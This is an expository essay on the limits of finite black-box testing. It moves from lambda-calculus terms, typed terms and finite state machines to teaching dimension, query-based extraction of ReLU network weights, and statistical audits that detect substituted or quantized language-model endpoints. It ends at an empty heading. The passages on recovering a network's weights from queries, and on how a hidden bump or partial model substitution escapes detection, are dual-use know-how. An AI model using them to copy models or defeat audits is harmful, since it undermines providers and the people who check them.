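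Someone might object that a term with a hidden loop is a strange thing to worry about, and that a wrong answer would be more realistic. Suppose, then, that the truncations end in K instead of Ω. Define L0 = K and L(n+1) = λx.λy.x(Ln y). The counting argument never looks at what comes after the last layer, so for any finite list of contexts in which I gives an answer, Ln gives one too for large enough n. And Ln eventually behaves differently in a way the tester can see. After 100 copies of I, L100 has become K, and the context

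[ ] I…I I (K False) True (with 100 copies of I before the last one)

returns True on L100 and False on I.

The proof still needs Ω, because a suite may contain contexts in which I gives no answer. One such context could apply the term to more and more copies of I, check after each copy whether the result still behaves like I, and stop when it does not. It would stop on every Ln and run forever on I, so it would separate I from all of them at once. On Jn this search gets stuck in the loop and never stops. In practice, nobody can wait forever to confirm that the search on I gives no answer. If only finished runs count as evidence, the truncations with a wrong answer also pass.

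### From the identity to every solvable term

The same method works for any term with a head normal form. Suppose M reduces to

λx1…xk. y N1…Nm

Add one more argument and pass it through Jn, with z a fresh variable:

Mn = λx1…xk.λz. y N1…Nm (Jn z)

If Mn had z in place of Jn z, it would be an eta-expansion of M and would behave like M. It would also behave like M with J z there, since J and I are equivalent. The rest of Mn is part of the context around Jn, so by the earlier argument, for any finite suite, some Mn passes. The new branch of Mn contains a ⊥. Breuvart shows that eta-expansions, even infinite ones, neither add nor remove any ⊥, so Mn is not equivalent to M. If M is I, this construction gives J(n+1).

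For the numeral c2 it gives λf.λx.λz.f(f x)(Jn z). The context [ ] P X I I Q returned True on c2 and on no other numeral, with P = λy.λz.z y, X = λq.True and Q = λx.False. With n = 4, the altered numeral also returns True:

```
(λf.λx.λz.f(f x)(J4 z)) P X I I Q
→ P(P X)(J4 I) I Q
→ J4 I (P X) I Q
→ J3 (P X) I Q
→ P X (J2 I) Q
→ J2 I X Q
→ J1 X Q
→ X(Ω Q)
→ True
```

The run uses up all four layers, and X then discards the loop. A different context, [ ] (K I) I I I I I, distinguishes the altered numeral from c2. It gives I on c2, but on the altered numeral it leads to J4 I I I I, which loops.

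Unsolvable terms are the exception, and with this kind of observation they are the only terms whose behaviour a finite set of tests can determine. They are all observationally equivalent, and the empty context alone distinguishes them from every solvable term. One test therefore determines the behaviour of Ω completely, but the evidence is a run that never ends, so the tester never sees an answer.

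The failure of finite suites thus follows from the continuity theorem, the comparison between a tree and its cut-off versions, and the equivalence of I and J. But this result depends on what the tester records. If the tester records whether a full normal form appears, as Morris originally did, the empty context already distinguishes every Jn from I, because each Jn contains a loop.

The interaction count of Accattoli and colleagues separates I from J, so the proof does not cover tests that observe this count, and for I the conclusion is false. Among closed terms, the single context [ ] I w is enough to identify I, which gives an answer there after one interaction. A head normal form with two or more leading λs interacts with both arguments, and one of the form λx.x N1…Nm with m ≥ 1 interacts a second time when it applies the context's I to N1. Observing the count does not make a finite suite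 enough for Y, whose tree is infinite. The terms λf.f(f(…(f Ω))) agree with Y on any finite suite, including the counts, if they have enough f's.

### Simple types: finitely many tests suffice

The untyped calculus allows any term to be applied to any other, and J depends on this. The simply typed lambda calculus has a base type ι and, for any types α and β, a type α→β of functions from α to β. A function of type α→β accepts only arguments of type α. This rules out self-application, so Ω, Y and J have no type. Every reduction of a typed term ends, and every typed term has a unique βη-normal form.

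Types also limit eta-expansion. A term of type ι→ι takes one argument, and since a value of type ι is not a function, the term can't be expanded further. Blondeau-Patissier and colleagues point out that every typed term has a fully expanded form, while in the untyped calculus expansion can always continue. This is what allows J to have infinitely many layers.

Richard Statman proved in 1982 that for typed terms a finite suite always exists. Statman and Dowek (1992), in *On Statman's Finite Completeness Theorem*, give a self-contained proof. Its central step is the following. For every closed term t of type α, there are finitely many terms w1, …, wp of type α→ι such that, for every closed term u of type α,

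t = u exactly when wi t = wi u for every i

Equality here means having the same βη-normal form. The tests are typed terms that may contain free variables, which stand for base values or for functions from base values to base values. The tester must now record and compare the whole normal form of wi t, because every run in this language ends and so whether an answer appears can't distinguish one term from another.

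The proof builds the suite in two stages. The first is a single test that measures how deeply nested the term is. Its arguments process each of their own inputs and put the results side by side, so the output's normal form is as deep as the term under test. This excludes every term whose depth differs from that of t. Only finitely many closed normal forms have the same type and depth as t, so the second stage needs one separating test for each one other than t. In the untyped calculus, the first stage is impossible for any solvable term, because no finite set of contexts can bound the depth of its Böhm tree when the only observation is whether the result has a head normal form.

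Statman's theorem turns these tests into a finite model, in which ι is a finite set and α→β is the set of all functions from the set for α to the set for β. For each t there is a finite model Mt in which a closed term u has the same value as t only if u = t. When t takes only base values or functions on base values as arguments, the set for ι has one element for each distinct subterm of type ι in the output of t, plus one for everything else.

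The identity I is the only closed term of type ι→ι, so a tester who knows the type needs no tests. At type (ι→ι)→(ι→ι) there are infinitely many candidates, the Church numerals. I is one of them, since c1 = λf.λx.f x is an eta-expansion of I. Applied to f and x, c1 gives f x, whose subterms of type ι are x and f x. So the model has three elements, which can be read as zero, one and "two or more". If x is zero, and f maps zero to one and the other two elements to "two or more", then c1 is the only numeral that gives one.

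The three elements can also be lambda terms:

U0 = λa.λb.λc.a  U1 = λa.λb.λc.b  U2 = λa.λb.λc.c

S = λu.λa.λb.λc.u b c c

S takes U0 to U1, and both U1 and U2 to U2. The context

λp.λq.[ ] S U0 q p q

then returns True on I and False on every other numeral. For example, with c2 in the hole, S acts twice and gives U2, which selects the last q.

So one test with a yes-or-no result is enough here, and this is true in general. Moreau and Nguyễn (2023), in *Syntactically and semantically regular languages of λ-terms coincide through logical relations*, derive from Statman's theorem that for every closed typed term t there is a closed typed term r that returns True on t and False on every other closed term of the same type. The test r is applied to a copy of the term in which some type B replaces ι throughout. In the example, B is the type of U0, U1 and U2. This replacement changes only the program's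 type annotations.

The guarantee holds only if the hidden term really has the type. J3 does not, and in the test for I it reduces as follows:

```
J3 S U0 q p q
→ S(J2 U0) q p q
→ J2 U0 p q q
→ U0(J1 p) q q
→ J1 p
→ λw.p(Ω w)
```

The identity function I would return p. J3 returns a head normal form with p at its head and a loop in the argument, so a tester who reads only the head variable would accept it. This test is enough when the candidates are the infinitely many numerals, but it fails against a term from outside that class.

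The suite also depends on the term the tester expects. Statman and Dowek note that no single finite model can distinguish all typed terms, because a finite model has only finitely many values for the infinitely many numerals. A model with three elements is enough to identify c1, but the construction for c1000 uses 1,002. A tester with no particular term in mind can't know in advance how large the model has to be.

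## State machines and small ReLU networks: when a finite suite is enough

Statman's theorem provides finite suites for typed terms because types restrict the alternatives. A limit on memory can do the same for machines that respond to a series of inputs. In a classroom puzzle from MIT OpenCourseWare, the machine is a box with a light and two buttons, 0 and 1. A student presses the buttons in many different orders for an hour and finds that 0 always turns the light off and 1 always turns it on. The puzzle is whether the student can now draw a diagram of how the box works.

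The obvious diagram has two states, "light off" and "light on". But another box could behave the same way for a million presses and then leave the light off for good. The student could not have told the two boxes apart in an hour, which is too short for a million presses. The second box has to count presses, so it needs about two million states. A student who knows that the box has only two states can be sure of the diagram after a few presses.

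Both boxes are finite state machines. Such a machine is always in one of finitely many states, and its current state and input determine its next state. Its output depends on its state alone, or on its state and the latest input.

### Moore's thought experiments

In 1956 Edward Moore published *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, a paper on what an experimenter can learn about a state machine without opening it. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no limit on how many states it might have. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same outcome, although a further experiment could distinguish them from the original.

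Vaandrager and Melse (2024) give a short argument that no finite test suite can rule out every machine that differs from the original in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a rival machine can copy the original for N inputs and then behave differently. Restarting the machine between tests does not help, because the rival's count of inputs restarts too.

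The rival needs extra states to keep count, so a limit on the number of states can rule it out. Moore showed that an experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows its number of states, n, and its possible inputs and outputs. He also assumed that inputs can take the machine from any state to any other, and that no two states behave alike.

This works because there are finitely many machines that meet these conditions, and we can list each one paired with every state it might currently be in. Whenever two entries on the list would respond differently to some input sequence, we apply that sequence. The response can match at most one of the two, so at least one entry comes off the list. Eventually all the remaining entries behave alike, and under Moore's assumptions they are then the same machine, apart from the names of the states. The argument could fail if the machine had a state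 it could never return to, because the experiment might leave that state early on, before we had observed how it responds to other inputs.

Nobody could carry out this procedure for even a moderately sized machine. A machine with ten states, two buttons and one light allows 10^20 choices of transitions and 1,024 choices of outputs, so the list starts with about 10^23 tables.

### The W-method

An engineer usually has a specification and wants to know whether a given box conforms to it. In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a much shorter suite for this task, now called the W-method. It assumes that the tester can reset the box to its initial state before each test. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write the suite as

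T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W

Each test has three parts. The first comes from C, a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the specification. Next come up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs from the alphabet Σ. The last part comes from W, a set of sequences that distinguishes every pair of states that behave differently. If a box has at most k more states than the specification and passes every test in T, it gives the same outputs as the specification on all infinitely many input sequences.

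Kocsis and colleagues use the example of a machine that reads a's and b's and accepts a word if its second-to-last letter is a. It has four states, and the words ε (the empty word), a, ab and aa lead to them. For W they take ε and a, so the tester looks at the answer straight away and again after one more a:

| Word leading to the state | Answer now | Answer after one more a |
|---|---|---|
| ε | reject | reject |
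| a | reject | accept |
| ab | accept | reject |
| aa | accept | accept |

The four rows differ, so a box that gives these answers has at least four states. If the tester knows that the box has no more than four, each row identifies one state, and the tester only has to find out where each letter leads from each state. For example, the words aab and aaba test where b leads from the state after aa. The specification accepts the first and rejects the second, which matches the row for ab, so b leads to the state after ab. With k = 0, the suite contains 14 words, none longer than four letters, and any machine with at most four states that passes it agrees with the specification on every word.

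The suite needs arbitrary inputs in the middle because the box may have extra states. If it has k states beyond those that C reaches, each of them is at most k inputs away from a state that C reaches. If the shortest route were longer, it would pass through more than k new states. The tester does not know the route, so the suite has to try every sequence of up to k inputs. Its size is therefore exponential in k, but for any fixed k it is polynomial in the size of the specification.

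The box with the light makes the growth easy to calculate. Here C contains ε and 1, and W needs only ε, because the light itself distinguishes the two states. If the tester watches the light after every press, 3·2^k sequences are enough:

| Extra states allowed | Sequences to run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,072 |
| 20 | 3,145,728 |

For k = 0, the sequences are 0, 10 and 11. A faulty three-state box that turns the light off on the third consecutive press of 1 passes all of them. It fails the suite for k = 1, which includes 111.

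### A lock with a six-digit code

Suppose a keypad with ten digits should do nothing, and a tester wants to rule out that it is secretly a lock that opens after some six-digit code. Such a lock needs only six states, to record how many correct digits it has received so far, from 0 to 5. A wrong digit takes it back to the start, and the sixth correct digit opens it.

The specification has one state, so the lock has five extra ones. The suite consists of all sequences of up to six digits, and the 10^6 longest ones include all the others. Any other suite would also need at least a million presses, because a press can open the lock only if the last six digits are the code, so each press rules out at most one code. At one six-digit sequence per second, the full suite takes eleven and a half days. A twelve-digit code requires only twelve states but 10^12 sequences, which would take more than 31,000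 years at one per second.

A lock takes far fewer tests when its code is known. Suppose the specification is the six-state lock, including its code, and the tester knows that the box has at most six states. C contains the first 0 to 5 digits of the code, and W can consist of its last one to five digits. Confirming that the lock works as designed then takes at most 6 × 11 × 5 = 330 short sequences, compared with a million to confirm that an apparently dead keypad has no code.

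### Which faulty machines a suite covers

Vaandrager and Melse point out that a black-box tester usually has no sensible way to set a small upper bound on the number of states. Each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double that number. Frederick Hennie noted in 1964 that the tests became impractical when the number of states could increase appreciably.

Vaandrager and Melse therefore limit how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are. They start from a set A of input sequences that lead to the specification's states, and assume that every state of the box can be reached by a sequence in A followed by at most k more inputs. This allows far more machines. One of their examples is a model with 55 states and 13 inputs of the FreeBSD 10.2 TCP server, the part of the operating system that handles network connections. With k = 2, the box could have up to 9,309 states.

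They proved that several existing methods, including the W-method, already give conclusive suites for this larger class. For the TCP server, the W-method with k = 2 uses at most 55 × 13^3, or about 121,000, combinations of an access sequence and three arbitrary inputs, each followed by distinguishing sequences. If the tester knew only that the box had at most 9,309 states, the same method would require every sequence of 9,255 inputs in place of the three.

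Some newer methods that produce smaller suites do not cover the larger class. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin (c) and then lets a person push through (p). The SPYH-method produces the five tests cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp, which catch every faulty machine with at most three states. One faulty machine with five states passes all five but fails on cpcp. All its states are within one input of those that ε and c reach, so the W-method with k = 1 would have caught it.

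The new assumption helps when the extra states, even thousands of them, are close to the known ones. It does not help with the six-digit lock. The lock's last state is five inputs from the start, so the tester still needs k = 5 and a million sequences.

Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic automata, which can have several possible next states, and to weighted automata, which output a number. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) proves that other suites are complete when the candidates meet additional conditions.

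### Teaching dimension

How many tests a class of candidates requires can also be studied without any reference to states. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a class C of yes-or-no functions. A teaching sequence for a function c is a list of inputs with the correct answers that fits c and no other function in C. The teaching dimension is the length needed for the hardest function in the class:

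td(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

A teaching sequence for c is also a test suite for a tester who expects c. If the system belongs to the class and gives all the expected answers, it must compute c. The tester may use a different suite for each expected function, as with Statman's typed terms.

Threshold functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 answer no below some number and yes from that number upward. Their teaching dimension is 2, because a no just below the threshold and a yes at it are enough to identify the function, and a longer range would not change this. On a continuous line, two examples can only narrow the threshold to an interval, though the tester can make that interval as small as they like.

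A tester who doesn't know what threshold to expect needs more examples. There are 1,048,577 possible functions, including the one that always answers no, so a binary search takes up to 21 questions. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways to learn a threshold. The remaining error is about 1/n after n random examples and about 1/2^n after n well-chosen questions, while a teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples.

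Now take N points and a class of N + 1 functions. One function is 0 everywhere, and each of the others is 1 at a different point and 0 elsewhere. To confirm the all-zero function, the tester has to check every point, since any unchecked point could be the one with a 1. So the teaching dimension is N. The keypad is an example in which the points are the codes and N = 10^6.

Goldman and Kearns use this class with the 0s and 1s swapped, so that it contains the all-one function and every function that differs from it at a single point, to show that the teaching dimension can be as large as the number of functions minus one. They also prove that whenever it is that large, removing a single function reduces it to 1. In the example with N points, the function to remove is the all-zero one. If the tester knows there is a 1 somewhere and expects it at a particular point, checking that point is enough.

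The class of single-point exceptions is easy to learn by another standard, because its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension is 1. This dimension is the largest number of points on which the functions in a class can produce every pattern of answers. When it is small, a moderate number of random examples is enough to find a function that is right on most inputs. If a function returns zero on a few hundred random inputs, that is good evidence that it is zero on nearly all inputs, but it does not rule out a single exception.

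### How bends reveal the weights of a ReLU network

Some neural networks belong to a class in which a few outputs reveal a great deal. A ReLU unit forms a weighted sum z of its inputs, adds a constant, and returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A ReLU network consists of layers of such units, and its output is a weighted sum of the last layer plus a constant. A network with one input and two units could compute, for example,

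f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3)

Below x = 1 both units return 0, so f is flat. Between 1 and 3 only the first unit is active and the slope is 2. Above 3 the second unit is also active and reduces the slope to 1. The graph therefore has three straight pieces and bends at the two points where a unit switches on.

Suppose the tester knows only that the network has one layer with at most two units, and makes six queries:

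| x | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The first pair of points lies on the line y = 0, the second on y = 2x − 2 and the third on y = x + 1. Consecutive lines meet at x = 1 and x = 3. The slope changes by +2 at the first bend and by −1 at the second, which gives the formula for f.

No other network with at most two units fits these six values. The points at 0, 0.5 and 2 are not on one line, so every candidate bends somewhere between 0 and 2. For the same reason, it bends between 0.5 and 2.5, between 2 and 4, and between 2.5 and 5. Two bends can meet all four conditions only if one is between 0.5 and 2 and the other is between 2.5 and 4. The candidate is then straight from 0 to 0.5, from 2 to 2.5 and from 4 to 5, so it follows the same three lines as f. In the same way, for a function with m bends, 2m + 2 queries, two on each straight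 piece, rule out every other function with at most m bends.

The queries cannot fully determine the weights. For example, ReLU(2x − 2) is the same function as 2·ReLU(x − 1), so doubling the weight and constant inside a unit and halving its output weight does not change the network's behaviour.

With several inputs, a tester can also use a bend to work out how a unit weights them. Suppose a network contains the term 5·ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂), and the tester has found a point where this unit switches on. Crossing that point along x₁ changes the slope by 15, and crossing it along x₂ changes the slope by 10, so the weights' magnitudes are in the ratio 3 to 2. Increasing both inputs at the same rate changes the slope by 5 instead of 25, so the weights have opposite signs. The tester still has to find out which side of the bend the unit is active on, for example by choosing inputs that change this unit's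 value before the ReLU slightly in each direction and leave the other units unchanged. The output stays the same on the side where the unit is off.

### Recovering whole networks from queries

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this idea into a method for networks with several layers. They search along random lines for points where the slope of the output changes, use these points to work out the first layer's weights, and then treat the next layer the same way. The search also finds points that come from deeper layers, but these give inconsistent weights when treated as first-layer points, so the method can discard them.

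The smallest network had 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units each, one output and 210 weights. Recovering it took 65,536 queries, while an earlier method needed about four million and was less accurate. A network with 4,020 weights took about 370,000 queries. The largest network, with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and about 100,000 weights, was trained to recognise handwritten digits. Recovering it took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the recovered network's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25 on any input in the normal range.

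Carlini and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the number and sizes of the layers, can submit any real numbers as input, and sees the network's full numerical output. They also assumed that the network uses only ReLU units and calculates with 64-bit precision. For networks whose layers grow wider, their method for finding the signs took time exponential in layer width.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial and applied its method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters from the predicted label alone, without the numerical scores. It is less clear how the effort of label-only recovery grows with the size of the network, which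 *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines.

In 2026, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, dropped the assumption that the tester knows the layers. Their method guesses the size of a layer, starting from 1, and looks for signs that the guess is wrong. If it guesses 23 units for a layer that has 20, the three surplus units contribute nothing to the output, so all the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. The method recovered the layer sizes correctly for every network they tested. The table gives the number of queries in their experiments, with the lower count where they tried two versions of their method:

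| Layer sizes, from input to output | Method of Carlini and colleagues, sizes known | Method of Shen and colleagues, sizes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10-20-20-1 | 456,000 | 913,000 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 301,000 | 281,000 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 692,000 | 562,000 |
| 784-64-64-10 | not listed | 8.4 million |

For the 10-20-20-1 network, Shen and colleagues gave their method the correct sign of each unit. The largest network, with about 55,000 weights, took 44 minutes. The method still makes the other assumptions from 2020: arbitrary inputs, full outputs, ReLU units and 64-bit arithmetic.

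*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) extends the approach to complete recovery from labels, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks still rely on high-precision arithmetic and on relatively small or simple networks. The attacks could not be applied to that paper's larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

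### Three extra units can hide a bump

The six queries above identified f because the tester knew that the network had at most two units. Suppose it may have five. Three more units can then add a narrow bump:

g(x) = f(x) + 1000·[ReLU(x − 4.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 4.5) + ReLU(x − 4.6)]

All three new units return 0 below 4.4. The bump rises with a slope of 1000 from 4.4 to 4.5, falls equally steeply from 4.5 to 4.6, and is 0 from there on because the three terms cancel. So g agrees with f outside the interval from 4.4 to 4.6, including at all six queries. But f(4.5) is 5.5 and g(4.5) is 105.5.

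A query at 4.5 would expose this bump, but three units can make another in any gap between neighbouring queries. As with the truncations of J, the alternative depends on the suite. A single extra unit is enough if it switches on above the largest query. In practice, computer arithmetic limits how narrow a bump can be, but this hardly helps the tester, since there are 2^50 (about 10^15) different 64-bit floating-point numbers from 4 up to 5.

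Carlini and colleagues' search can also miss such a bump. It compares the slopes at the two ends of an interval and skips the interval if they are equal. The slope of g is 1 at both 4 and 5, so the search would skip the interval between them. With many inputs, the same three units produce a thin ridge across the whole input space. Most long lines cross the ridge, but the slopes on either side are still equal. Carlini and colleagues mention that a faster version of their search can also miss bends when several units switch within one interval. They report that this does not happen in practice, but the networks they tested were not designed to hide anything.

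A tester who knows the size of the network can notice a missed bump, because finding only two bends in a network of five units means that something is missing. Without such a total, the method of Shen and colleagues finds the size of the last hidden layer by adding units until the recovered network reproduces the outputs on a finite sample of queries. If the sample had no point between 4.4 and 4.6, the method would find two units for both f and g. The recovered size is therefore reliable only if the queries reveal every unit's bend.

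A minimum distance between bends can replace the limit on network size. Suppose the tester only cares about inputs from 0 to 5, and knows that the bends are at least 0.1 apart and at least 0.1 from either end. Then 201 evenly spaced queries, 0.025 apart, determine the function on that range, even if the tester doesn't know how many units the network has. A bump needs three bends, so it must be at least 0.2 wide, and several queries fall inside it.

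## Systems whose answers vary: a repeated benchmark and a check on model endpoints

A ReLU network returns the same number whenever it receives the same input, so a tester has to query each point only once. A language model's replies usually vary. The model gives a score z_i to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

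It then draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 0, the higher-scoring token is drawn 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.5.

The model's behaviour at a prompt is therefore a probability distribution over replies, and each reply is one draw from it. One correct reply does not determine the distribution even at the tested prompt, because it rules out only the distributions that never produce that reply. A model that is right 60% of the time, for example, will pass a single try more often than not.

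At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, but replies from commercial services still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. In computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. A server processes requests in batches, and the order depends on the batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the service. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, which agreed for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers.

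### Humanity's First Exam

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. A model that is right 97% of the time on each independent try has only about a 74% chance of being right on all of ten tries (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

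The team wrote 321 initial questions. At least one of five models had got each question wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers had to agree that the question was simple and relatable and that a failure would be surprising. The team then wrote close variants of each question, for example by renaming things or changing the layout of a picture, and kept a variant only if at least one model failed it too. Four people answered each initial question without tools. The team removed questions that fewer than three of the four got right, along with others that were ambiguous or had faulty answers. This left 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

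Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model is right on 16 tries, four on each question in a family. If it was right on c of its six tries at a question, the chance that four of those six, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c,4) / C(6,4)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is 1 for six correct tries, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product over its four questions, so a single mistake in 24 tries reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

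The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 86% on the strict score. The last column below shows what the strict score would be if all 16 tries were independent and had the same chance of success.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries in a family | 16 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
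| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

The models did much better than the independent calculation predicted because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case, with an average chance of 97.5% of answering a question correctly on all four tries and 97.9% of answering it correctly at least once. It got about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. A tester therefore learns little about this model by repeating a question. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

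Trying a variant is more informative. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score would be 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. So passing one question is weak evidence that a model will pass the others in its family. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant and only 11 on the other three questions combined.

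Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting a model reason for longer helped mostly with text. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

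These figures do not estimate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. But most of the 18 models came out after the selection, so the questions were not chosen because these models had failed them. Six tries are also few, since a model that is right 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting all six right.

### A two-sample test for endpoints

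A company that offers a language model online gives customers an endpoint, an address to which their software sends prompts. Customers see the replies but not the model's weights. To save money, the company might store the weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization, or replace the model with a cheaper one. Detecting either change from the replies is harder than with a deterministic system, because two endpoints that serve the same model will also give different replies.

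Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem in statistics: given a pile of replies from each of two sources, decide whether both piles could have come from the same distribution. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. In their main simulations these were 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
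2. Collect an average of ten replies per prompt from the endpoint, and as many from a trusted copy of the model.
3. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Calculate D, the average number of matches between two trusted replies, plus the average between two endpoint replies, minus twice the average between a trusted reply and an endpoint reply.
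5. Draw both piles from the trusted copy many times and calculate D each time. If the D from step 4 is larger than 95% of these values, conclude that the endpoint differs.

Suppose a reply is a single token, A or B. The trusted copy gives A half the time, and the endpoint gives A 90% of the time. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.5, two endpoint replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and one reply from each matches with probability 0.5. So D is about 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the endpoint also gave A half the time, D would be 0, apart from chance variation.

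The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. The median power was 77.4% across quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. The test nearly always detected that a different model had replaced the expected one, except within the Llama family, where power was about 75% for some pairs.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They accepted an endpoint if it matched the published weights at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven differed from both, some by a lot. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, for example, was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

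As Gao and colleagues point out, counting matches position by position can miss a difference between two models. Suppose one model replies "yes yes" or "no no" and the other replies "yes no" or "no yes", each choosing between its two replies with equal probability. They never give the same reply. But two replies from the same model match in one position on average, and replies from different models always match in exactly one. D is therefore 0, and more samples will not help. Comparing whole replies would reveal the difference at once, but if replies are long, a small sample may contain no two that are identical.

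### Smaller changes and partial substitution

Later tests improved on this by recording more or by choosing better prompts. Some endpoints report the log probability of each likely next token, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these values in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to detect when a model changes. They send the letter "x" repeatedly at two different times, ask for one token per request, and compare the average log probabilities. This method can detect a change as small as a single training step.

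They compared methods by how often a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 50%, the 2024 test reached 67%, and their method reached 91.5%. At the prices they used, checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with the 2024 test. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

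In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only its replies. They look for prompts to which the model, at temperature 0, sometimes starts its reply with one token and sometimes with another. The two tokens are then nearly tied, so a slight change in the weights can make the model choose the same one every time. If one token were clearly more likely than the rest, the same change would usually have no visible effect.

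Their monitor draws three replies to each of five such prompts. If both tokens are equally likely, the three replies to a prompt agree a quarter of the time, and all five sets agree in only one check in 1,024. If all the ties have broken, all five sets agree in every check. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, they found lasting changes at eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which a 14-billion-parameter model had replaced a 7-billion-parameter one. Knowing where one model has near-ties barely helps to predict where another has them, so the tester has to search again for each model. Böhm's separating contexts likewise depend on the terms they separate.

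A provider may also replace the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lets the chance of substitution depend on the prompt, and recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that the provider cannot single them out.

This is harder to detect because honest providers also use different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests whether the replies fit any of a range of legitimate settings. It measures how improbable each reply is under the claimed model, then fits a single temperature to the whole batch, which accounts for most of the effect of legitimate settings. Finally, it counts the replies that are still far too improbable.

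When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. Its false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was at most 6.9%. In the experiments with short replies, the 2024 test and the rank-based test had no power to detect 10% substitution when adjusted to allow for the same legitimate settings.

The new method also failed completely when the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The power was zero, even with 400 requests. When another provider served the same substitute, the power was 69% with 200 requests.

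Other tests compare an endpoint with stored fingerprints of known models. *KBF* (2026) tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models and failed to flag 13, all of them upgrades. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to identify the substitute and estimate its share of the requests.

### What "no difference found" means

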